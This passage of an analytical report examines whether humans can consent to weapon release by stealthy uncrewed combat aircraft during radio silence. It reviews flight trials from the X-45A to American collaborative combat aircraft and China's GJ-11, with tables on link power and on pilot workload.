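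A deeper objection to the formula is that the principles Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues set out for the conduct of war do not reduce to a single sum. Discrimination forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however much an aircraft costs. Proportionality weighs the expected harm to civilians against the value of the military objective, not the price of the attacker's equipment. The people who choose the figures also belong to the side that would lose the aircraft, while the civilians who could be harmed have no say in them.

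The calculation can still help a planner choose among options that are already lawful, such as asking early, asking at the target or going home. The planner can leave H as a number of people instead of converting it to money, and state how many aircraft the commander is prepared to lose to avoid killing them.

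## What the X-45, X-47B, Taranis and nEUROn trials showed

Any measurement of how risky it is to ask for release consent probably came from the flight trials of a stealthy demonstrator, an aircraft built to test technology rather than to fight. Four have flown in the West with a fair amount of publicity: the American X-45A and X-47B, the British Taranis and the European nEUROn. Their sponsors mostly wanted to know whether such aircraft could fly, land, hide from radar and find targets. Three of the four programmes also had a person approve attacks.

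### The X-45A and its three commands

Boeing built two X-45As for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to test whether uncrewed aircraft could attack air defences. They made 64 flights between May 2002 and August 2005.

On 18 April 2004, an X-45A carried an inert, satellite-guided 250-pound bomb over the US Navy's range at China Lake in California. The human operator gave three commands: target confirmation, arm, and cleared to release. According to DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004), the aircraft then determined that it was within range, opened its bay doors and dropped the bomb from 35,000 feet. The bomb hit within a few feet of the target.

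Official pages disagree about the date, mainly because there were two drops, one in March and one in April. On 20 March, an X-45A released an unguided bomb over Edwards Air Force Base to check that it would fall clear of the aircraft, according to DARPA's *J-UCAS Makes History, Drops Inert Bomb* (2004). The Air Force Flight Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test* reports that the March bomb landed within inches of a truck, which would be surprising for an unguided bomb, and places the April drop at Edwards too. Documents from the time settle the date and place of the April drop, which was guided. Boeing (2004) announced on 18 April that it had taken place that day at China Lake, and DARPA's release of 19 April dated it to "Sunday", which was 18 April. SpaceWar's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004) reprints DARPA's release under the date of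 4 May, so readers of that copy could take the Sunday to be 2 May.

The order of events matters for human control because the operator consented before the aircraft's software set the moment of release. DARPA does not give the interval, which was presumably short. But software that can store consent for one minute could store it for four hours, and the same three commands would then amount to pre-authorisation. A bomb dropped from 35,000 feet also takes at least 47 seconds to fall, and unless it has its own link, nobody can act on new information during that time.

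The trials reveal little about what the operator could see. Davis, in *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon*, reports that the March flights tested whether the aircraft could send the operator a radar image within limits of time and bandwidth. FlightGlobal's *Next stage of demonstrator development to involve multiple vehicle co-ordinated flight* adds that the image was stored. The flights therefore tested the link's capacity, and nobody had to recognise a target in a fresh image. To take a fresh image, the aircraft would have had to switch on its radar, and so transmit before it sent the operator anything.

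### Two X-45As and threats outside the plan

The flight of 4 February 2005, which the test team called Peacekeeper, came closer to testing how the aircraft would handle an unexpected missile launcher. Both X-45As were on patrol, 25 miles apart, when simulated emissions from a missile site alerted them, according to Aviation Week's *Two Boeing X-45A*. Their software compared the two aircraft's positions, fuel and simulated weapons, and worked out which should attack. That aircraft changed course, and the pilot on the ground consented to the simulated strike. A second, disguised threat then appeared, and the other X-45A "destroyed" it.

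The Air Force Flight Test Center mentions consent for the first of these attacks but not for the second. Boeing (2005) leaves the same gap in its account of the final exercise on 10 August, in which the aircraft attacked two simulated targets. The most likely explanation is that the writers left out a repeated step, but an assessor would want to know whether the pilot consented twice or gave one approval that covered both attacks. *J-UCAS Multi-ship Coordinated Flight Testing at Edwards*, a Boeing presentation (Wise, 2004), describes an operator "always in the loop" who can overrule anything the system does. Such a veto works only if the operator notices in time.

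Dividing up targets also requires the aircraft to communicate with each other. DARPA's *X-45A J-UCAS Begins Block 2 Flight Demonstrations* (2003) names Link 16 as the datalink for this, and Link 16 transmits in all directions. According to Wise, aircraft in formation reported their positions to each other over the link to keep a safe distance. On one formation route, engineers simulated a link failure, and one of the X-45As automatically broke formation. That is a sensible way to avoid a collision, but it means the formation depended on transmissions that an aircraft in strict radio silence would not make.

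Wise also says that an X-45A that lost contact with its operator switched to a contingency route, and the operator had to reset it before it returned to the normal plan. Losing contact is a fault on a test range, but planners intend it on a silent mission. According to the presentation, the contingency route could coincide with the normal one, so planners could have let the aircraft keep flying its normal route without contact. This applies to navigation, and Wise does not say whether the aircraft could still have released a weapon.

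The programme's work on route planning may be its most useful result for a silent aircraft. In 2003 DARPA expected the mission control system to plan a way around a newly discovered radar. Boeing (2005) reported that by June 2005 an X-45A had made its own new flight plan when testers switched on several simulated missile-site emitters. An aircraft that can do this has one less reason to contact its operators. In the August exercise the two aircraft also planned their own route into an area of 30 by 60 miles, and the pilot approved the plan before they entered. DefenceTalk's *X-45A J-UCAS completes test flight program* lists determining which targets were off-limits among the tasks, but does not explain how the aircraft did so.

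In a separate test of long-distance control on 9 December 2004, a pilot in Seattle took over an X-45A nearly 900 miles away in California. Aviation Week's *X-45A transfers control in mid-flight via satellite* gives the length of the flight as 46 minutes. Davis's *‘Line of Sight’ test brings out tactical side of X-45A* reports that the Seattle pilot sent four changes of speed and altitude, and the aircraft carried out all of them. In January, the team passed control of both aircraft to a second ground station, which represented one near the fighting but was 100 feet from the first. Neither account mentions an attack, so these flights are evidence that a pilot could steer the aircraft remotely, but not that a person could remotely consent to its use of weapons.

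All of this evidence comes from the people who ran or sponsored the programme. The Pentagon's testers had planned to assess the aircraft's military usefulness between fiscal years 2007 and 2012, but their plan was still in its initial stages, according to the Department of Defense's *Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS)*. The joint programme ended in early 2006, before the assessment was due.

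### The X-47B, which carried no weapons

Northrop Grumman's X-47B is the best known of the four and has the least to do with release consent. The US Navy used it to test whether an uncrewed jet could operate from an aircraft carrier. On 10 July 2013, an X-47B took off from a base in Maryland, flew for 35 minutes and landed on the USS George H.W. Bush. Northrop Grumman reported that a mission operator aboard the ship took control of the aircraft and monitored the flight. The aircraft flew the approach itself, under the operator's supervision. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, had modified the ship's equipment so that the aircraft, its operator and the ship's staff shared one digital network.

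Defense Media Network's *Details of the X-47B’s First Autonomous Carrier Landing* reports that the same X-47B landed a second time that day, then broke off a later approach by itself after a subsystem failed. This is good evidence that a machine can stop when it detects a fault in itself, but it would not detect an error in the plan, such as the wrong address for a building.

On 22 April 2015, an X-47B took more than 4,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker. AIN's *X-47B Accomplishes First Unmanned Aerial Refueling Mission* (2015) notes that the two aircraft "exchanged refueling messages" during the refuelling. F-117 pilots had joined their tankers in 1991 without using the radio, so the uncrewed aircraft transmitted more than a crewed one had needed to. This may not matter much, since tankers usually stay well away from enemy air defences, but a plan that requires radio silence from take-off could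 not include this method of refuelling.

The X-47B programme proved that uncrewed aircraft can land on ships and refuel, but its official name, Unmanned Combat Air System Demonstration, has probably encouraged people to cite it as proof that they can also fight. According to Electronic Design's *Autonomous Aerial Refueling Highlights Command-Control of Unmanned Aircraft*, neither X-47B carried weapons, the Navy ran no sensor tests, and the design was meant to demonstrate operations within 50 nautical miles of a carrier.

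### Taranis and a link meant to stay hidden

Taranis is the only one of the four whose maker publicly claimed to have solved the radio problem. BAE Systems first flew it on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*. The trials took place at the Woomera test range in South Australia. In the first phase the aircraft had ordinary blade antennas that stuck out of its skin, and engineers gradually introduced flush ones.

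For the second phase of the trials, the Taranis team had replaced every antenna with a "signature control" version. BAE Systems' *Taranis demonstrates stealth capabilities in second phase of flight trials* (2014) reports that the communications system let the aircraft stay in touch with its mission commander "without giving away its position to the enemy".

That claim depends on the link's power, its beam and how it spreads the signal. The new antennas do not support it, because they reduce only the aircraft's radar echo. BAE Systems gave no figures for the link and did not name any receiver that had been tested against it and failed to detect it. The claim may well be true at some distance and for some receiver, but nobody outside the programme can say which.

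The company's engineers later gave the Royal Aeronautical Society more detail about the link, which ran in a straight line between the aircraft and the ground station. AIN reports that they had to plan for manoeuvres that might "blank" it. A turn towards a target could therefore interrupt the link while operators were deciding whether to attack. The engineers also valued Woomera for its "benign electromagnetic environment". With few other transmitters nearby, a link is easier to maintain. A weak signal is also easier to notice, so a passive receiver there would have been a hard test of how well the link was hidden. None of the engineers mentioned such a test, but the ministry had not authorised them to discuss a third phase of flights, completed in August 2015, which could have included one.

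Taranis requested consent earlier in an attack than the X-45A did, before it had worked out an attack profile. At a set waypoint it entered a box of airspace where it could choose its own path and search for objects such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. It sent the mission commander a picture of anything that matched criteria people had specified beforehand. After an approved attack, it assessed the damage and attacked again if someone authorised it. One target could therefore require two approvals, with further transmissions for each.

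The attacks in the British Taranis trial were simulated, and AIN understood in 2014 that the programme had no plans to drop a weapon (*Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator*). Testers inserted imaginary missile sites to see whether the aircraft would steer around them. Eleven people in the ground station looked after the one aircraft: the mission commander, a pilot, two people running the aircraft's systems and sensors, a flight test engineer, a range safety officer and five technical specialists. The trial is therefore very limited evidence of how carefully a single operator would check pictures from four aircraft.

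### nEUROn and its recognition software

Dassault Aviation of France led the six-country project that built nEUROn, which first flew on 1 December 2012. In *nEUROn*, a 2014 presentation, Louis, Marchetto and other engineers from the partner companies put the aircraft's radar signature at between a hundredth and a thousandth of an older combat aircraft's. That would cut a radar's detection range by a factor of roughly three to six.

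One of the main goals was to detect and recognise relocatable ground targets automatically, with an optical sensor, "without being detected". The infrared sensor sat behind a flush window, so using it did not reveal the aircraft. But when the software recognised a target, the aircraft sent the picture to the ground station over a real-time datalink, and an operator there confirmed the target and authorised firing. The presentation treats the silent sensor as part of the stealth design and does not discuss whether a defender might detect the transmission.

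Two operators ran nEUROn with "no stick / no throttle". They cleared steps such as starting the engine, taking off and firing. The wider command network sent news of new threats or targets through the ground station, and the aircraft then replanned its own route. If nEUROn had been receiving but not transmitting, it could therefore still have avoided a new threat that somebody else had spotted, but it could not have asked for consent.

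Louis and colleagues estimated how often the software would detect and recognise targets by running it on large sets of synthetic images. Engineers can test far more scenes this way than they could fly over, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the images resemble real ground. The presentation gives no error rates, so an assessor cannot tell whether the operator would mostly see real targets or trucks mistaken for targets.

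nEUROn did face real defensive sensors. Dassault tested the datalink in a first phase of flights in France and then flew most of a second phase against operational systems, in what Dassault Aviation's *nEUROn* (2015) calls infrared and electromagnetic "signature/detection confrontations". Twelve sorties followed in Sardinia against radars on the ground and in a Eurofighter, according to Leonardo's *Full success for the Neuron flight test campaign at Decimomannu*. For these, engineers had added stealth treatment to the doors over the antennas and access bays, which AIN (2015) shows in a photograph.

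On 2 September 2015, in Sweden, nEUROn dropped a 250 kg bomb from its internal bay. One aim of the programme, according to Dassault Aviation's *nEUROn Press Background* (2012), was to release a weapon under the time pressure of "a fast decision loop". Dassault Aviation's *Programme Milestones* gives the date, the place and the weight of the bomb, but not how fast the loop was, who was in it or whether the software had found the target.

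### No reported test against a passive receiver

| | X-45A | X-47B | Taranis | nEUROn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2002–2005 | 2011–2015 | 2013–2015, later ones secret | Since 2012 |
| Human's part | Approved the plan and the attack | Supervised landings and refuelling | Approved a target from its picture | Confirmed the target and authorised firing |
| Link | Line of sight and satellite; Link 16 between aircraft | Network shared with the ship; messages to the tanker | Line of sight, said not to reveal position | Real-time datalink to the ground station |
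| Weapons | Two inert bombs, then simulated attacks | None | Simulated attacks | One 250 kg bomb |
| Opposing defences | Simulated | None | Simulated | Real radars and infrared sensors |
| Consent tested against a passive receiver | Not reported | Not applicable | Not reported | Not reported |

All three programmes that practised consent sent it over a working link that the testers were free to use. None of the accounts describes an attempt to detect the request for consent with a passive receiver. The choice of Link 16 for the X-45A suggests that hiding the transmission was not yet a priority.

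nEUROn is the likeliest exception. "Electromagnetic" detection can mean listening as well as radar, and between 2016 and 2018 the French procurement agency flew it against further "operational or experimental systems", including one from Spain. One of these could have been a passive receiver. Even so, the aircraft would have had to send a target picture during the same flight for the result to bear on consent, and Dassault describes the datalink tests and the detection trials as separate phases. Both the French and the British governments would have good reasons to keep a result secret, whether it was good or bad. A reviewer with the right clearance could ask for the third phase of Taranis and the nEUROn campaigns after 2015. Without those, nobody can cite either aircraft as evidence that a person can approve an attack without exposing the aircraft.

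There is also no account of one of these aircraft going silent for a long period and then releasing a weapon under pre-authorisation. The silent mode in BAE Systems' Farnborough scenario existed only on display screens.

Operators also approved every request reported in the accounts, and none of the accounts records how long they took or whether testers ever included a false target. The closest example to a refusal is in *Boeing X-45 / X-46* (Parsch, 2005), which describes the operator changing the priority of the targets during the final X-45A mission, after which the aircraft replanned. The trials showed that engineers can build an approval step into the software, but not whether the person at that step would catch a mistake. The laboratory studies of hurried operators are better evidence on that question, despite their limits.

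### What followed each programme

The US Air Force left the joint programme in 2006 and turned to a new crewed bomber. Boeing's larger X-45C, which was meant to have a combat radius of more than 1,200 nautical miles, never flew. The Navy continued alone and chose the X-47B over Boeing's design in 2007. The Navy's next carrier-based uncrewed jet, the MQ-25, is a tanker, so it raises no question of consent to weapon release. The office that ran the X-47B trials manages the MQ-25, and NAVAIR (2023) describes that office testing a military satellite link with a helicopter.

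Taranis and nEUROn led to a £120 million joint study by Britain and France, which covered ethics and the human role as well as engineering. The two governments then planned to spend about $1 billion each on demonstrators close to an operational design, for completion by 2025. Instead, they joined separate fighter programmes with other partners, and the joint aircraft was never built.

In October 2024, France announced a stealthy combat drone to accompany the F5 version of its Rafale fighter after 2030. Dassault expects the design to draw on nEUROn, which has now made more than 170 flights. With crewed Rafales in the same operation, the person who gives consent could be in a nearby cockpit instead of a ground station.

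## Checking control from a nearby crewed aircraft

American and Australian programmes plan to have a fighter pilot, or an operator in a larger control aircraft, fly near the collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in the same operation and approve their use of weapons. The approval is sent over a short, directional link that is harder to detect. That person may also be able to see the target with their own aircraft's sensors. The US Air Force intends to field about 1,000 CCAs, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, so many future consent decisions may depend on this arrangement.

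### The MQ-28 missile shot of December 2025

On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Woomera range. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reports that the missile destroyed its target, a small jet-powered drone.

According to Boeing (2025), the MQ-28, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A control aircraft took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F, flying in formation with the MQ-28, found and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

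Air Data News writes that the E-7A operator held "engagement authority". Boeing uses the vaguer phrase "engagement oversight" but is clear that the authorisation came from the E-7A. It does not say how long the operator took to decide, or whether the operator could still have withdrawn consent just before launch.

In the trial, a crewed fighter supplied the target information. This is the most useful feature for a silent mission, because an MQ-28 could have received both the target's position and the consent to fire without transmitting. But the trial did not test this, and Boeing does not report any limits on transmissions. The F/A-18F is not a stealth aircraft, and the E-7A is a converted airliner with a large radar on its back, so neither had much to gain from silence. The MQ-28 also carried its missile externally, where it reflects radar. Egan (2026), in *MQ-28 stealth expands mission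 options for customers*, reports for Boeing that tests have confirmed the aircraft's low radar signature, but gives no figures and does not say whether it was carrying a missile.

According to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025), the scenario fits one job Australia has in mind for the MQ-28, escorting E-7As and tankers. An escort stays near the aircraft it protects, usually well away from enemy air defences, so it has little reason to keep radio silence. The shot is therefore good evidence for control of an escort, but weaker evidence for control of an aircraft sent to attack a defended target.

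### American trials in 2025 and 2026

The American trials have mostly tested cockpit control and missile firing separately:

| Date | Trial | Known human role |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | F-22 and MQ-20 over Nevada | The F-22 pilot commanded the MQ-20 |
| By mid-July 2026 | A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target | An operator decided on release |
| Summer 2026 | CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters | The fighters did not control them |
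| Early October 2026 | F-22 and one YFQ-44A | The F-22 pilot gave high-level directives |
| By 10 November 2026 | CCAs flew in formation and practised air combat | Unclear |
| November 2026 | A YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target | An operator sent commands |

None of these trials is known to have restricted the aircraft's transmissions.

Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that the pilot in the 2025 flight used a tablet, and TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* adds that the tablet worked through a new computing module in the F-22. The October 2026 flight was the first in which an F-22 controlled an actual CCA. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the YFQ-44A's software turned the pilot's directives into manoeuvres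 and simulated combat tasks. This flight is better evidence than the test in which a parked F-35 commanded an MQ-20 by satellite, because the pilot was also flying a fighter. But the pilot directed only one CCA, and directing it to carry out a task is not the same as giving release consent.

The two missile firings are evidence that a CCA can launch a weapon on command. The targets were digital, existing only as data, so nobody had to look at a real aircraft and decide whether it was hostile. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reported the first firing in July. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reported that the second took place over the Navy's China Lake range. Neither the official account of the YFQ-44A shot nor Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*,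 gives the operator's location. The operator need not have been in a cockpit, since a YFQ-42A followed commands from an operator on the ground during an earlier flight of more than four hours, according to Air Force Times.

The second firing matters more for stealth. Rogoway notes that the YFQ-42A can carry missiles in an internal bay, while the YFQ-44A has to carry them under its wings. If external missiles make an aircraft easy to detect by radar, it gains less from radio silence. A programme office that wants radio silence for both aircraft should be able to justify it for each.

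### Who consents, and what happens when contact is lost

The U.S. Air Force statement that reserves every weapon release for a human operator also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the service's major weapon programmes. He says CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These positions are compatible if the pilot approves a particular target and the software handles the range, the bay doors and the launch, as it did on the X-45A.

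Radio silence and human control are harder to reconcile if the parameters of the pilot's order are loose. When a pilot orders an attack on one aircraft within the next minute, the pilot has chosen the target, but an order to attack any fighter that enters a block of sky lets the software choose it. A reviewer should ask for the full list of parameters a pilot can set and which ones the pilot may leave blank.

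Public statements are less clear about what a CCA does when it loses contact. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one, gives the background in an article of his own views. According to Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, older aircraft that lose contact follow a fixed set of actions that people approved beforehand, but the newer software may not follow a script. He doesn't say what a CCA would do with its weapons. He does mention that Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter organisation, has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals. A reviewer with access to them could look for answers to these questions:

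- Does losing contact lock the weapons?
- If the pilot has already approved a target, does the approval stand, and for how long?
- Does the software distinguish a broken link from silence that its own side has ordered?

A rule that sends a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) home after two minutes without contact would end every silent mission. Planners would have to switch the rule off, which would also remove a safeguard against real faults.

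*An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), a retired general's account of a panel of Air Force officials, explains that the service keeps flight-safety software separate from mission software and can update the mission software alone. One officer hopes to fly, send criticism to the developers and have an improved version the next day. This is a sensible way to improve tactics, but if the rule that holds a weapon until a human approves is part of the mission software, an overnight update could change that rule too. The Air Force expects to choose its main supplier of mission software by summer 2027, so officials still have time to write the rule into the contract.

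### How distance changes the link

In the earlier example of a directional link, an aircraft needed about 6 milliwatts to reach a partner 50 km away. Doubling that distance takes four times the power and doubles the range at which a listener in the beam can detect the link:

| Distance between partners | Power needed | Detectable in a single look | Detectable by a listener that averages | Width of the beam at the partner |
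|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.25 mW | 2 km | 20 km | 1 km |
| 50 km | 6 mW | 11 km | 100 km | 5 km |
| 200 km | 100 mW | 44 km | 400 km | 21 km |

Control from a crewed aircraft works well at 10 km. If the crewed aircraft is 200 km away, the averaging listener from the earlier example can detect the link from twice that distance, and the beam sweeps across a much larger area. These generic figures include no spare power to resist jamming, which a real link would need.

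CCAs are likely to fly far ahead of the fighters at times. Rogoway expects them to operate "right at the leading edge of combat". In one CSIS scenario, a flight leader finds more enemy aircraft than expected, sends the CCAs to jam and harass them, and pulls the crewed fighters back to regroup. The link gets longer just as the CCAs reach the enemy. The fighters' own sensors may lose the target, so the pilot would depend more on pictures from the CCAs.

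A chain of CCAs could relay the messages. Four 50 km hops together take a quarter of the power of one 200 km link, and each hop is detectable from only a quarter as far away. But every aircraft in the chain has to transmit. If each hop works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, a message gets through all four only 81 percent of the time.

### When the pilot has to be silent too

The US Air Force will pair its CCAs first with the F-22, a stealth fighter whose pilot has the same reasons to avoid transmitting as the CCA, and one more, because there is a person on board. Whether the pilot can control a weapon depends on which of the two aircraft may send:

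| Fighter | CCA | What the pilot knows | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends | Sends | What both aircraft see | Approve, refuse or recall |
| Sends | Only receives | What the fighter and other sources see | Approve, refuse or recall |
| Only receives | Sends | What both aircraft see | Watch |
| Only receives | Only receives | What the fighter and other sources see | Watch, if the target is in view |

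The arrangement in the third row appeals to an air force that wants to protect its pilots, because the cheaper, uncrewed aircraft does all the transmitting, as the uncrewed radar picket does in the naval proposal. The pilot can then follow the attack closely but cannot stop it. A reviewer who hears that a pilot will be "monitoring" the CCAs should find out whether that pilot is allowed to transmit.

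A pilot behind the CCA has to transmit towards the defenders to give consent, but that takes only milliseconds. The CCA needs seconds to send the pilot a picture, but it transmits away from the defenders, which is safer. Asking for consent could therefore add very little exposure when the fighter is close behind its CCA.

Small risks add up over a campaign. If each answer adds an assumed 0.1 percent chance of losing the fighter, the chance of losing at least one fighter over 100 answers is about 10 percent. Unlike the loss of a CCA, this loss includes a pilot. Boeing lists lower risk to crewed pilots among the advantages of the MQ-28, and requiring a pilot to transmit near the enemy reduces that advantage. Commanders will therefore feel pressure to approve more targets before the silent phase, or to approve them in broader terms.

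An E-7A avoids part of this conflict because its radar already reveals it, so a few radio messages add little to its exposure. It can broadcast a go-ahead to a CCA that stays silent. But it has to stay well back because it isn't stealthy and carries about a dozen people. If it stays 300 km back, every distance in the 50 km row of the link table becomes six times as large. That matters little if the CCA only receives, since the E-7A does the transmitting, but it matters a great deal if the CCA has to send back a picture.

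### How much one pilot can decide

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming". Once CCAs and their sensors are connected, he said, "we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026) reports the remarks in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* and notes that the number of CCAs per pilot is still unclear. Proposals have ranged from three to eight.

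Cropsey wants the decisions to become simple and intuitive, like using a phone. His warning deserves some credence because he is one of the officials responsible for buying the equipment. But he gave no measurements, and he mainly wanted faster decisions in battle rather than better scrutiny of targets.

Search supplies a rough number. The pilot of a fighter flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy might have time for only one input to the CCAs every five minutes. Shared equally, that gives:

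| CCAs per pilot | Time between inputs to each CCA | Distance flown at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 75 km |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 225 km |
| 8 | 40 minutes | 600 km |

Search uses five minutes to illustrate a bad case, and a pilot would not attend to the CCAs in turn while one was waiting to fire. But if two CCAs request consent at the same time, the second may have flown 75 km before the pilot gets to it, so a pilot can be 10 km away with a perfect link and still be unavailable.

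One of the two remedies Air Force officials propose is to give orders that state the result wanted. Aerospace America quotes an officer at Air Combat Command who says CCAs respond to "intent-based commands", which let one operator manage several of them. This works for flying, but a weapons order such as "clear that group of aircraft" approves several targets at once, so the pilot must already have checked each one.

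The other remedy is practice. Cantwell reports that pilots at first demanded as much information and detailed control as they could get, then asked for less as they gained confidence, particularly in simulators. This reduces their workload, but it also leaves them less information for checking the software, and people in the laboratory studies did worst when they had little to check a machine's advice against. Before accepting a display that shows less, a tester could insert wrongly labelled targets into the simulator and count how many the pilots reject with each version.

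### Cockpit or command centre

CSIS compared control from the cockpit with control from a command centre in three imaginary air campaigns against a strong opponent. Its authors see a trade-off between reacting quickly to events and directing many forces towards one objective. Radio silence affects each of the missions they consider differently:

| Mission | Where CSIS would put control | Effect of radio silence |
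|---|---|---|
| Attacking enemy fighters and air defences | Cockpit | The pilot has to transmit close to the enemy |
| Defending an area against aircraft and missiles | Command centre or control aircraft | Small, since most of the fighting is over friendly territory |
| Planned attacks on supply lines | Command centre | The link is long, but people can approve fixed targets beforehand |
| Searching an area for mobile targets | Cockpit | Each new target needs a new exchange |
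| Supporting troops in contact | A controller with the troops | The controller's radio can give away the troops' position |

The authors want pilots to have high-capacity links with little delay, but they don't discuss emissions control. Except for support to troops, the missions for which they most want cockpit control are those where radio silence is likely to matter most. They base their comparison on reasoning from invented scenarios and military history, and they call for war games and exercises to test it.

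Command may also change hands in flight. In another CSIS example, enemy fighters threaten a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command centre takes the CCAs from a group of F-35s and sends them to help, leaving the F-35s to continue at greater risk. Trevithick reports that the American services want their operators to be able to exchange control of CCAs seamlessly. The person handing over control and the person receiving it both need to know who can consent to weapon release. If the handover message is lost, both may think they can approve a shot, or neither may think it is their job to stop one. A CCA keeping radio silence can't report whose orders it is following.

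### The case for more independent CCAs

The link may be long, the pilot silent and everybody busy, so one response is to let the CCAs do more by themselves. Search argues that operators should expect surprising behaviour from the software and judge it on its merits, instead of treating every surprise as a fault. If they won't, he writes, the Air Force should buy ordinary remote-controlled drones or missiles. The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) had a different emphasis, expecting success in combat to depend mainly on how well CCAs team with humans.

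In Search's own flight test, the software had to hold a speed and altitude inside a marked area the first time it flew one of these aircraft. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. He could do this because he saw the turn and had a working link. In radio silence, nobody can judge whether an unexpected action was appropriate until the aircraft returns. Cantwell's panel wants software that can explain after a flight what it did and why, which would help the next crew but not anyone the aircraft had already attacked.

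One of Search's proposals, which would suit silent missions well, is that the Air Force rate a task as harder for the software when operators are less available to give commands than the task requires. Under strict silence, one side cannot transmit at all, so a silent hunt for mobile launchers would get a very high difficulty rating, and a silent flight to a fixed bunker a much lower one.

The argument for letting the software fire without asking is stronger in air combat. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 250 metres per second, close 10 km in the 20 seconds that a text request for consent might take. Waiting could lead to the loss of the CCA and, more seriously, the death of the pilot it is there to protect. The pilot can reduce the delay by approving an attack on a particular enemy aircraft early, for a minute at a time, and renewing the approval while it stays a threat, but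 this doesn't help against an attacker nobody has noticed.

Search expects software to control the aircraft one day from engine start to the return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment".

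## What is known of control over China's GJ-11 and Russia's S-70

Australia and the United States have said that a human authorised each missile shot. China and Russia have published much less about their stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft, the GJ-11 and the S-70, and much of that comes from people who want the aircraft to look good. An assessor can still learn something by sorting the claims into official and state-media statements, physical evidence such as satellite images or wreckage, inferences by outside analysts, and official footage, which can prove that an aircraft flies but seldom shows who is controlling it.

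### The GJ-11 in service

The GJ-11 is a tailless flying wing that weighs more than 10 tonnes at take-off, by a Chinese commentator's estimate. A prototype first flew in 2013, and China displayed a mock-up in a Beijing parade in 2019. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released an anniversary film in which a GJ-11 flies beside two crewed jets, a J-16D built for electronic warfare and a stealthy J-20 fighter. On 9 November 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed the GJ-11 close up and announced its first live-fire strike. The state newspaper Global Times covered the broadcast in *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026).

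| Kind of evidence | What there is | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Official footage | Take-off, formation flight, close views of the weapons bay doors | The aircraft flies and has an internal bay |
| State-media statements | In service by November 2025; a hit with the first weapon; operators control the whole flight | What China wants people to believe, which may be true |
| Physical evidence | Satellite images of GJ-11s at two bases | At least three aircraft exist, and some have left the test sites |
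| Outside inference | Crewed fighters may control it | A plausible arrangement that nobody has confirmed |

CCTV says the 2025 film revealed that the GJ-11 had entered service. TWZ's *China's Stealthy GJ-11 'Mysterious Dragon' Soars Out Of The Shadows* (2025) had already said that the film alone could not prove this. It gave more weight to satellite images of three GJ-11s at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet near the Indian border, between 6 August and 5 September 2025, and took them as a strong sign of at least operational testing. Sakurai (2025), in *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip*, wrote that the type was thought to have been operational for several years. The disagreement is partly about what "operational" means, since a unit can receive an aircraft long before the aircraft drops a live weapon.

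The strike is poorly documented. Global Times gives no date, target, weapon or distance. It reports that two operators "worked closely with their comrades" and hit the target with the first round. Song Zhongping, a military commentator whom the newspaper often quotes, says only that the aircraft has "likely" achieved combat capability. A week later another commentator, Zhang Xuefeng, was less cautious. He said the hit came in training and that the GJ-11 achieved combat capability the moment its munitions struck, according to Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026). That is a low standard, since an X-45A hit within a few feet of its target in 2004 and the type never entered service.

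Foreign coverage confirms less than its volume suggests. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, attributes its account of the strike to Beijing. Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV*, relies on Song's comments to Global Times for the claim that the aircraft has a radar-absorbing coating, and notes that the footage alone can't reveal what the coating is made of. He also considers the GJ-11 a relatively high-end aircraft, unlike the cheaper American CCAs. If he is right, China risks a more valuable aircraft when the GJ-11 transmits.

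### Operators in a mobile cabin

CCTV says operators sit in a command cabin and "control the entire flight", sending instructions to manage the aircraft's attitude (its angle in the air) as conditions change. Training sessions usually last more than six hours and sometimes run for days. A transport aircraft can carry the whole cabin to the front.

These words could describe several arrangements, and only some of them allow radio silence:

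| What "control the entire flight" might mean | What the aircraft has to send | Room for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Operators steer it by hand | A continuous stream of flight data | None |
| Operators give instructions and check the results | Regular reports, and pictures for some decisions | Between reports |
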